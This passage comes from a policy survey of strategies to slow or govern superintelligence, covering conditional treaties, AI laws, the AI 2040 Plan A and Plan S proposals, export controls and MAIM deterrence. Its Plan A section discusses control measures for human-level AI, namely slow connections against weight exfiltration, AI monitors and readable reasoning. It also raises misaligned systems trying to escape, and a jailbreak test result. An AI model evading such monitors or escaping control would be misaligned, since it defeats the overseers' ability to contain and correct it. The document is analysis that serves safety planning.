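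If the coalition grew, the superpowers' incentives might change, because each would know that the other could join and help isolate it. Amadori and colleagues think this could turn a race to build superintelligence into a rush to avoid being the last country outside the coalition.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

A small country that embargoed the United States by itself would suffer badly and achieve nothing. A conditional treaty removes this risk, because countries can ratify it early without being bound until enough others ratify it too. Amadori and colleagues propose an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population.

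Suppose the European Union, Britain and Japan ratified first. They produce roughly a quarter of the world's GDP at market exchange rates, so they would pass the economic test. But they have only about 8% of the world's population, so the treaty would not yet take effect and none of them would have to give up any trade. If India then ratified, the members' share of world population would rise to about 25%, and the duties would bind all of them at once. Without India, they would need a group of countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico. India could therefore ask for a lot in return for ratifying.

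Under these rules neither superpower could block the treaty, since the rest of the world can reach both thresholds without them. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't.

One country can also make its own restraint conditional on what other countries do. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes an American pause on training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the total for GPT-4. The government would ask for a pause from every company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. It would urge other countries to take similar steps and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. American licensing rules would follow within about a year. The warning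 would work on a government that feared an unrestrained United States, but less well on one that mainly wanted time to catch up, because it could prolong the talks while the pause lasted.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require rigorous oversight of developers above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the developers' work if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" in that a pause would depend on the level of risk, rather than on the number of members.

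### What existing laws can do to a developer

Laws already in force show that one government can regulate AI companies based elsewhere, though these laws fall well short of a halt. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in ControlAI's training licence. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

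Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model and tell the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Commission can therefore shut an American or Chinese model out of Europe, but it can't stop a company from training one in Texas or Hangzhou. The rules probably wouldn't apply at all to a developer that let only its own researchers outside Europe use a model. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, because the models doing the AI research might never go on sale.

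California has a much weaker law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for firms that spend billions on computing.

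The California law doesn't require developers to hire outside auditors, and it doesn't let officials stop a training run. Compulsory audits might uncover problems that a company had left out of its own reports. But unless a regulator could act on the findings, the company could pay its fine and carry on. The law's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company is based, though California would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese company that did no business there.

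### Whether development would simply move abroad

Opponents of unilateral rules often say that developers would leave a country that adopted them. The country would then lose its AI industry and any influence over how the technology developed, and the world would be no safer.

This objection is stronger against some countries' rules than others. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a developer leaving the United States would have trouble finding enough chips beyond the reach of American law. Leaving Britain would be much easier, and a British limit on training might do little more than move the training elsewhere. The European rules are harder to escape by moving because they apply to models sold in Europe, so a developer would also have to give up its European customers.

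Countries that never adopted any rules could still race ahead. MIRI has answered this objection to its own agreement by arguing that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. That is plausible for a group that includes the United States, but much less so for a small country acting alone.

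Supporters of early national rules also reply that such rules build the institutions a wider agreement would need. A government that licenses developers has to hire people who can test models, decide which abilities are dangerous and find out where the large data centres are. This takes years. The staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch has the same advantage, since governments can start on it before they have the political will for a full agreement.

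Belfield shows how an inspectorate could grow in this way. Governments would begin by testing frontier models and developing the international network of AI safety institutes. They would then use the AI summits, a series of meetings between governments and companies that began in 2023, to develop safeguards. Next they would monitor whether companies kept to the safeguards, and then run trial inspections of data centres. The first steps do little to restrain anyone, so if superintelligence came quickly, it might arrive before the inspectors had any rules to enforce.

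National rules might also set a precedent, since a diplomat can more easily ask another country to adopt a rule that companies already follow than one that nobody has tried. Miotti points to human cloning, which he says the United States, China and Russia all gave up despite its possible economic and military value. By June 2026 he was calling for a similar ban on superintelligence, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But cloning was an easier case, because no large industry depended on it and countries that gave it up had little reason to fear the ones that didn't.

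## A verified slowdown in which development continues

A halt has to last until someone works out how to align a superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a plan for governments that doubt they could sustain a halt that long. The United States and China would pause training, put nearly all the world's AI chips where each could inspect the other's, and then let companies build more capable systems at a pace both governments accepted. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040, ten years later than in the project's scenario without a deal.

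### A recommendation in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but the group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and thinks its events are plausible enough to aim for.

In the story, the American government always chooses wisely, while everyone else follows their own interests and tries to thwart the Americans when that serves them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains this premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Readers can therefore use the scenario to judge whether the deal would suit China and whether the safeguards would detect cheating, but it is not evidence that an American president would choose this course.

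Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* briefly lists four other plans sketched alongside Plan A. In Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, everyone races, and Plan S is a shutdown. Mowshowitz takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, and says anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it because it has real downsides.

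### Why not faster, and why not slower

Proponents of a verified slowdown oppose going fast for much the same reasons as MIRI. AI systems that nobody has learned to align could take control, or the few people who command AI could use it to do so. Even if neither happened, society might not cope with so much change in a year or two. The proponents differ from MIRI mainly in how much they fear waiting.

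They expect any treaty to end eventually. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons for about thirty years, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after decades without progress on AI safety, the race would start again, perhaps between governments with worse relations than today's.

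Hidden chips also make waiting dangerous. The paper estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and assumes that a rival has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A slowdown could tolerate some cheating if its work were finished within that time.

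Better technology would also make it possible to train a dangerous system on ever smaller computers, until inspectors could no longer find them all. MIRI's limits have the same problem. Governments could delay this problem with little sacrifice, but preventing it might require authoritarian controls or a general slowing of economic progress.

Astral Codex Ten adds a consideration that the scenario's main text leaves out. AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and the risk of such disasters accumulates while the world waits. As alignment research makes AI safer, the world reaches a point where further delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Alexander thinks this point is decades away, not centuries.

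These arguments explain why the authors want results within a decade or two, but they don't show that anyone could solve alignment by then. Alexander says the authors regard the dates as provisional and would recommend going more slowly if the work proved harder, but a longer slowdown would give the agreement more time to fall apart.

### From counting chips to resuming training

The main steps in the scenario run as follows:

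| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029–2030 | The United States and China agree a deal, declare their compute, pause training and set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Companies resume training under a shared ceiling on capability, which rises over time |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries stop at the level of the best human experts |
| Around 2040 | Governments hand some authority to AI systems they trust, and superintelligence follows |

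Each country would first declare its compute. The two governments would take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers, with inspectors from both sides checking compliance. They would find older chips much as MIRI's inspectors would, by looking at electricity use and sales records.

Nobody could start new training runs during the search and the negotiations. Data centres could probably keep running models to answer users' questions, with inspectors checking that they did nothing else. Without this pause, each government would have a reason to drag out the talks while its companies trained the strongest models they could.

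Owners would then move their chips into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could see what the chips were doing. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls these data centres "whitesites" and expects the monitoring equipment, which doesn't exist yet, to take a year or two to get ready. The paper would still recommend the plan if the equipment took longer, though it accepts that the delay would make the plan riskier, slower and more expensive.

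Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, rejects some critics' charge that tracking chips this way is an "Orwellian dystopia". Tracking makes the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side has to believe the other's promises. The main burden would fall on chip makers and data centres, although tracing the last few per cent of old chips would mean looking into many smaller buyers.

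Under Plan A, companies would resume training only once the monitoring worked, and their systems would have to stay below a capability ceiling. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, as long as the systems below it seemed safe. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits on training until alignment was solved, and would lower them as methods improved.

The scenario doesn't explain how to decide when the ceiling should rise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario describes in detail how national regulators would bind companies, but hardly describes how Washington and Beijing would settle what the regulators should allow. If American officials thought a new model safe and Chinese officials didn't, the two sides would have no set way to resolve the dispute short of destroying each other's data centres. MIRI's draft at least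 has a council with rules, even if each superpower can block it. Plan A needs such rules more, because the two governments would have to reach a new agreement every time the ceiling rose.

### The long stop and the handover

In the mid-2030s, both countries would stop raising the capability ceiling once it reached about the level of the best human experts. The plan sets the limit there on the view that people could still control such systems without being sure of their motives. Control here means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if its motives are harmful.

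Operators would keep the systems in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch these systems and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Companies would keep the models' written reasoning readable, because they would no longer be in a race that rewarded designs that were faster but harder to understand. Researchers would build some misaligned systems on purpose, under tight security, to study what they tried to do. If a system made progress towards escaping, people would be ready to bargain with it.

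The systems would spend the following years on alignment research. A billion copies working for ten years would do ten billion researcher-years of work, far more than human scientists could manage. In the scenario, the stop lasts about five years and ends when people are very sure they can build AI systems whose goals they can trust.

The AI Futures Project is betting that guards and monitors would make such systems safe enough to use for alignment research, but MIRI doubts this. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to give up on modern methods altogether, and that people who had come so far would be unlikely to listen.

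The plan has some room for error. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, a reader questioned whether humans would still have any choice in a world with millions of human-level systems. An author replied that governments could stop at a lower level if control looked too weak, or extend the stop if alignment took more time. These adjustments help only if governments notice the problem, and the authors worry most that a harmful AI design could pass every safety check.

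Under the plan, governments would give trusted AI systems the final say over a few dangerous powers, called the "sovereignty layer", around 2040. Elected or party leaders would still make policy, but if a president tried to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI system in charge of the missiles would refuse. The plan's rationale is that once AI is trustworthy, the remaining dangers come from people who might break the deal or start a war.

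Superintelligence needn't come soon after the handover. It does in the scenario, but Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the needs of the story. If the trusted systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should wait.

Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. The plan's economic model projects that the average person would become about 200 times richer during the 2030s. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would do paid work by the middle of that decade. The American government would support the rest with a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment to everyone, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035.

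Growth on this scale could undermine the agreement. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about nine times as much as China's over ten years, and China would have reason to fear for its safety. Governments would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them could monitor.

### Open research and closed models

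Under the plan's four principles, governments should buy time, make AI research transparent, spread the benefits and power of AI widely, and keep everything they do reversible. The pause, the ceiling and the long stop buy the time, and the other three principles determine how companies would work during that time.

Under "total research transparency", every leading company would have to publish its algorithms and give outsiders access to its models. A government that saw a company in a rival country trying something dangerous could object, and the two governments might agree to ban it. Outside researchers could also check a company's safety claims, or look for biases it had secretly trained into a model. No company could pull far ahead by keeping a discovery to itself.

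Companies would not publish their models' weights. In the projection without a slowdown, only two months separate AI at the level of top experts from superintelligence, so a covert project that obtained an expert-level model could reach superintelligence very quickly. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own machines can refuse to help a customer design a biological weapon, but it can't stop a copy on someone else's computer from helping.

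People everywhere could still use the models as customers. Wide access is meant to prevent any one company or government from being the only one with advanced AI, and the citizen's dividend would give ordinary people a share of the wealth. But the companies and the governments that license them could still cut customers off.

### Why add chips and hold back algorithms

A developer can make AI more capable with more compute or with better algorithms. Plan A relies mostly on more compute because governments can count, monitor and, if necessary, destroy chips, but they can't take away a better algorithm once researchers understand it.

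Suppose training a certain model takes a month on a million chips. A covert project with 10,000 chips would need 100 months, more than eight years. If the legal data centres grew tenfold, their owners could train far bigger models, but the covert project would still need 100 months to train the original one. If researchers instead found an algorithm ten times as efficient, the covert project could finish in ten months.

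The AI Futures Project assumes a gap of this kind. In its discussion, one author said that the covert project has about 500,000 H100s or the equivalent, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips go into AI research, so the covert project has about a two-hundredth as many chips as legal researchers have.

Plan A argues that publishing algorithms would slow their development, because a company spends less on research if its competitors can use the results for free. MIRI's draft would instead ban the research. Plan A would allow some of it, partly because nobody could solve alignment without also learning a little about how to make AI more capable.

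Publication alone probably wouldn't slow research enough, because the first company to use a new method would still gain something and scientists like to publish. Someone in the same discussion reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

Regulating ideas is hard. One reader gave a hypothetical example in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and the method also makes the model slightly smarter. By the time American regulators have raised it with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so no leader wants a diplomatic crisis. The reader doubted that rules on ideas would slow progress by more than half, and was much more confident that governments could control physical things such as chips and factories.

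Someone at Lightcone who worked on the scenario draws the opposite conclusion from the one it presents. Under a variant called "Plan A*", governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Governments would not have to police ideas, but better algorithms would help covert projects as well as legal ones. The choice depends on whether a government finds it easier to suppress discoveries or to cope with their spread.

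Others object to the openness itself. One reader feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to limit advanced knowledge to people with security clearance. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if both governments then knew of such an algorithm, since each could run it in secret. An author added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan has no way to contain such an algorithm once it is discovered, so the answer to the first reader relies on discouraging the discovery.

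### How Mutually Assured Compute Destruction would work

By the mid-2030s the world would have far more AI chips than today. If the agreement then broke down, both countries could use them to race faster than they can now, which is the overhang problem. MACD is meant to ensure that few of the chips would survive a breakdown.

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada, which borders the United States. The plan uses these hosts because they are the places where each country's chips would be least secure against its rival's army. The hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy.

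According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, American chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Either country could disable the other's chips just by withholding the messages.

Suppose the United States secretly used its Mongolian data centres to train a model above the ceiling. If Chinese auditors discovered this, China would stop the messages and destroy the buildings. American and Canadian forces would then move to seize China's data centres in Canada, and China would destroy its own chips there to prevent their capture. Both countries would lose almost all their compute, even though only the United States had broken the agreement.

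The threat is meant to remove the reward for breaking the deal, since whoever cheated would lose the chips they hoped to use. Governments could also use the same system to go back to weaker AI if something went badly wrong. The messages would matter even if both sides had enough missiles, because a chip that survived an attack or left the site in a lorry would still stop working without the messages. This leaves open whether a government would carry out the threat, and whether the government attacked would accept it without starting a wider war.

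Both countries would agree to MACD beforehand and build it into their data centres, whereas MAIM relies on ordinary sabotage, which needs no permission from the target. An agreed system could be quicker and more certain, but neither country could set it up alone.

The locations have drawn practical objections. A reader pointed out that Mongolia's electricity grid is far too small for American AI. An author replied that so much computing would require new power stations anywhere, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Kyle Corbitt, who couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily invade it.

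Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says that building so many data centres makes sense only if adding compute quickly brings large benefits, inspectors can verify what the chips do, and MACD works.

### What companies, other countries and China would get

Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would continue to train models and sell their services. They would have to use monitored data centres, publish their algorithms and make a convincing case that each new system was safe. The paper predicts that the leading American companies will strongly oppose the plan, because they have the most power to gain from a race.

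A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would stay private. A government that feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would probably want to take over the companies, and the American government already has some legal powers to do so. Nationalisation might make the deal easier to enforce, but it would put AI in fewer hands, which the AI Futures Project is trying to avoid.

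Most other countries would join after the United States and China had set the rules. They would have little say over those rules and would agree to follow them in return for data centres, access to the models and part of the wealth. Alexander describes including them as a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because they couldn't do much with AI on their own. That may be true of most of them, but the plan needs Canada and Mongolia to host the data centres, and companies in Taiwan and elsewhere to make the chips.

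China would join mainly because it was losing the AI race. American companies own more than ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that advantage would probably compound once AI does the research. A deal would give China open access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so Beijing could trade a likely defeat for a near tie. China's leaders would also have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI or of a society changing too fast.

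This motive depends on timing, because China would have less reason to settle for a tie if it caught up first. But Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the same American lead that might persuade China to negotiate could make the United States unwilling to share.

Another reader objected that what is good for China may not be good for Party leaders, who might not want citizens to become rich and hard to control. Someone replied that the alternative is worse for the leaders, since an American superintelligence could remove them from power or kill them. That argument would persuade leaders who already believed superintelligence was near, but the person making it conceded that China's leaders seemed to see AI as an ordinary, if important, economic and military technology.

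### Plan S, the much longer shutdown

Under Plan S, governments would stop companies from making frontier AI more capable and keep the stop in place for years or decades. This is much closer to MIRI's halt than to Plan A. Plan A treats it as a serious alternative, and one of its authors said in the AI Futures Project's discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A."

Plan A and Plan S can overlap at first, since both begin with a pause. In its preferred form, Plan S stops development for several years while the world works out a safe way forward, and then development resumes. The plans differ mainly on what to do once a reliable agreement exists. Plan A would use the agreement to build more capable AI early and put that AI to work on alignment, while Plan S would wait.

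The paper says Plan S is the better choice if the deal looks stable and more capable AI would add more danger than help. It favors Plan A because of the risk that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade and start another race. It says a well-run Plan A would probably work, but that this is uncertain.

Plan A has to survive for about a decade too. The best argument that it would last when a shutdown might not is that it gives people something to lose. Citizens would receive growing payments, companies would have products to sell, and both governments would see progress. Under a shutdown, the main benefit would be a disaster that didn't happen, which voters and leaders may find easier to forget. If Plan A collapsed, the world would still have some of the alignment research the plan was meant to produce.

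A reader suggested that governments could make a shutdown last by destroying many existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that even a country that left the agreement would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train a leading model, which would give others time to negotiate again. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 would matter little beside Plan A's enormous data centres, but could give its owner a real advantage in a world with hardly any other chips.

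The case for waiting also depends on what people would do with the time. Some supporters of a long shutdown hope that safe ways to raise human intelligence would leave later generations better able to solve alignment. Kokotajlo's team gives this less weight because smarter people might also build superintelligence faster. It sees as much promise in improving public understanding of AI as in raising intelligence. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry thought the world might grow more peaceful over the next century, as Europe has since the 1920s. If that is right, a long delay would help even without a scientific breakthrough.

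Soares prefers Plan S but doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal. He can imagine governments starting Plan A, seeing evidence that alignment was harder than they had hoped, and shutting development down. To do so, they would have to stop an industry that was already making their citizens rich.

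## Keeping a lead or threatening sabotage without an agreement

Plan A can't begin until the United States and China sign a deal, and each may doubt that the other would sign one or keep to it. Some planners therefore prefer strategies that don't need a rival's consent. A country can keep its AI ahead of everyone else's and use the lead to make the technology safe or to negotiate from a stronger position. It can also threaten to sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, which is the idea behind MAIM.

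### From an "entente" to a two-year lead

Two essays from 2024 shaped the case for keeping a lead. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would decide which countries dominated the rest, so the United States had to stay ahead of China. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the allies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries would then have to either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits or face armies with better AI.

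Anthropic's *2028*, a policy post from May 2026, updates the argument with two scenarios. In the one Anthropic hopes for, the American government tightens its controls on chips, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use that lead to set the rules for advanced AI, and the United States has more leverage to win China's cooperation.

In the other scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheaper systems abroad. Anthropic thinks such a close race would also make AI less safe, because companies would rush to release models and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

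Anthropic first asks the government to tighten control of chips by stopping smuggling, keeping Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. It also wants Congress to make clear that it is illegal for Chinese companies to use fraudulent accounts for distillation. Finally, it asks for help selling American AI abroad, so that other countries don't come to rely on Chinese systems.

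Anthropic believes Chinese companies have stayed close largely because of these loopholes. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. They could do this because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

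American AI is about seven months ahead of Chinese AI by Epoch AI's measure, so Anthropic hopes to roughly double or triple the gap within two years. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at that range. It cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger controls. But American companies already own more than ten times as much as Chinese ones and are still only months ahead. A longer lead would have to come mostly from cutting off smuggled chips, rented chips and copied outputs, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how much of China's progress depends on them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures that would weaken its Chinese competitors.

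Some observers expect a shortage of compute to push Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods, which would shrink the lead. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. This is plausible, and the need for compute would matter more once AI systems were running the experiments.

### Controls on a country that has made no promise

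Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country could get AI chips by signing and accepting inspections. American export controls don't give China that option, because they bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips however carefully those companies test their models. The controls therefore treat them as non-compliers from the start, even though nobody has given them rules to follow.

This limits what export controls can achieve. A company that rents chips abroad hasn't broken a promise, and Beijing has no duty to stop it. The controls also don't reward good behaviour, so while they might keep careless companies from building stronger models, they give those companies no reason to take more care. Anthropic complains that only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly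 malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but it thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Any bargain would therefore come after the controls had worked.

Keeping a lead requires help from companies and allied governments, though not China's consent. Firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make much of the chipmaking equipment and many of the chips, and American chip designers have to give up sales to China. Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided". David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

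Sacks and Anthropic both want the world to use American AI. They differ over selling chips to China partly because people in Washington disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive soon. If AI is about to change the balance of power, keeping China short of chips for two years could matter enormously. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people) a harmful distraction. As Transformer points out, a government that agrees with him has much less reason to give up chip sales.

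### How to spend a lead

A lead helps with safety only if the people who have it are willing to lose some of it. Suppose American developers are 18 months ahead and stop for a year to work on alignment. They finish six months ahead, about where they are now. If they instead keep the full 18 months to bargain with, they haven't used any of it on safety. None of the measures Anthropic asks for would determine how much of the lead to use, or who could order the companies to stop. If alignment takes decades, as MIRI fears, an 18-month lead would not be enough.

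A national project might at least give someone the authority to stop. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but considers how to make one safer. It suggests that the government might take most of the available compute using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. This could end large private training runs without nationalising the companies, though it is disputed whether the Act allows it.

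In her design, Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject each new model. The developers would have to show that a model was safe before moving to the next stage. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Other staff would plan for theft or military threats by rivals and develop ways to verify a future agreement. If the evidence showed that the project couldn't build AGI both quickly and safely, its leaders would have to be ready to give up the attempt.

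That would be hard for a project whose purpose was to beat China. The board might have to recommend a halt just when intelligence agencies were reporting that China was catching up.

Hastings-Woodhouse also asks what the project would do if it succeeded. She wants a plan for using a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away rivals' sovereignty, and without provoking them to attack. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

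### Whether racing brings on the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the assumptions of those who advocate a race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. They conclude that, under these same assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous.

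China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, they argue, and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid that risk if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that hard. Or China might hold back because it still hoped to win, which would require a close race and leave no time for safety. A longer lead would give American developers time to be careful, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

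Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States pays for a lead that it can't keep, but if they can't, force may be China's only remaining option.

Even a country that won the race could lose control of its AI system. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that an overwhelming advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave researchers little time to test their methods of control. If the system did stay under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. A coup would become much easier, which undermines the hope that an American victory would protect democracy.

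Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is avoidable, using a simple game in which two states can each race or hold back. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state would therefore rather hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. Inspections could solve this trust dilemma by giving both states enough confidence to hold back.

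The payoffs determine how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. This threshold is low because a lone racer gets only 2 points. If the lone racer got 9, *p* would have to be above one half. If it got more than 10, racing would be the better choice however much the state trusted its rival. Advocates of a lead in effect give the lone racer a much higher payoff than Katzke and Futerman do, because they expect a careful American project to go well.

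Katzke and Futerman's example shows how a frightened government could decide to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. A verification system that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

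Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. If power shifted gradually, China would have less reason for a desperate attack, though the United States would also gain less from being first. But Anthropic also expects the leader's models to help build their successors and so widen the lead. The stronger this effect is, the closer Anthropic's position comes to the one Katzke and Futerman criticize.

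The critics' account of war is also uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose a race but doubt that either country would readily start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They add that leaders might still take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, and cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war.

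The two sides also disagree about whether China is racing at all. Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to lead in AI and notes that it has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Rendall and colleagues say China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool its compute for a national project. The heads of several Chinese companies do say they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American counterparts.

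China's published strategy can't rule out a secret plan to race, but the lack of a large national project is better evidence that it isn't racing, because such a project would be hard to hide. If China isn't yet racing, an American campaign for dominance could persuade its leaders to start. A participant at a Shanghai AI conference in 2025 said that the Trump administration's talk of "global dominance" had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

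### How MAIM would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same fear of attack but argue that it could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang had paid for a newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. But in the paper, the three warned that a country that tried to win outright would invite sabotage.

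Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the country that feels threatened. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Second, China therefore sabotages American AI or threatens to. Third, the United States slows down to avoid a world war. The roles could be reversed, and Russia might have even more reason than China to sabotage because it can't compete in AI.

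Delaney guesses that the steps have probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay American AI by at least six months. He notes that the steps affect one another, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the Americans to fight.

China has little to fear from an American superintelligence if its own is nearly as good. MAIM therefore matters most if an intelligence explosion widens the gap between the two countries.

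MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power deters an attack by being able to strike back. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before its rival's project succeeded. Its supporters compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Under the proposal's escalation ladder, a government starts with limited and mostly covert interference in a rival's AI project, moves to open attacks on the project if that fails, and finally threatens wider hostilities. Each step shows how seriously the government takes the matter and gives the rival a chance to back down.

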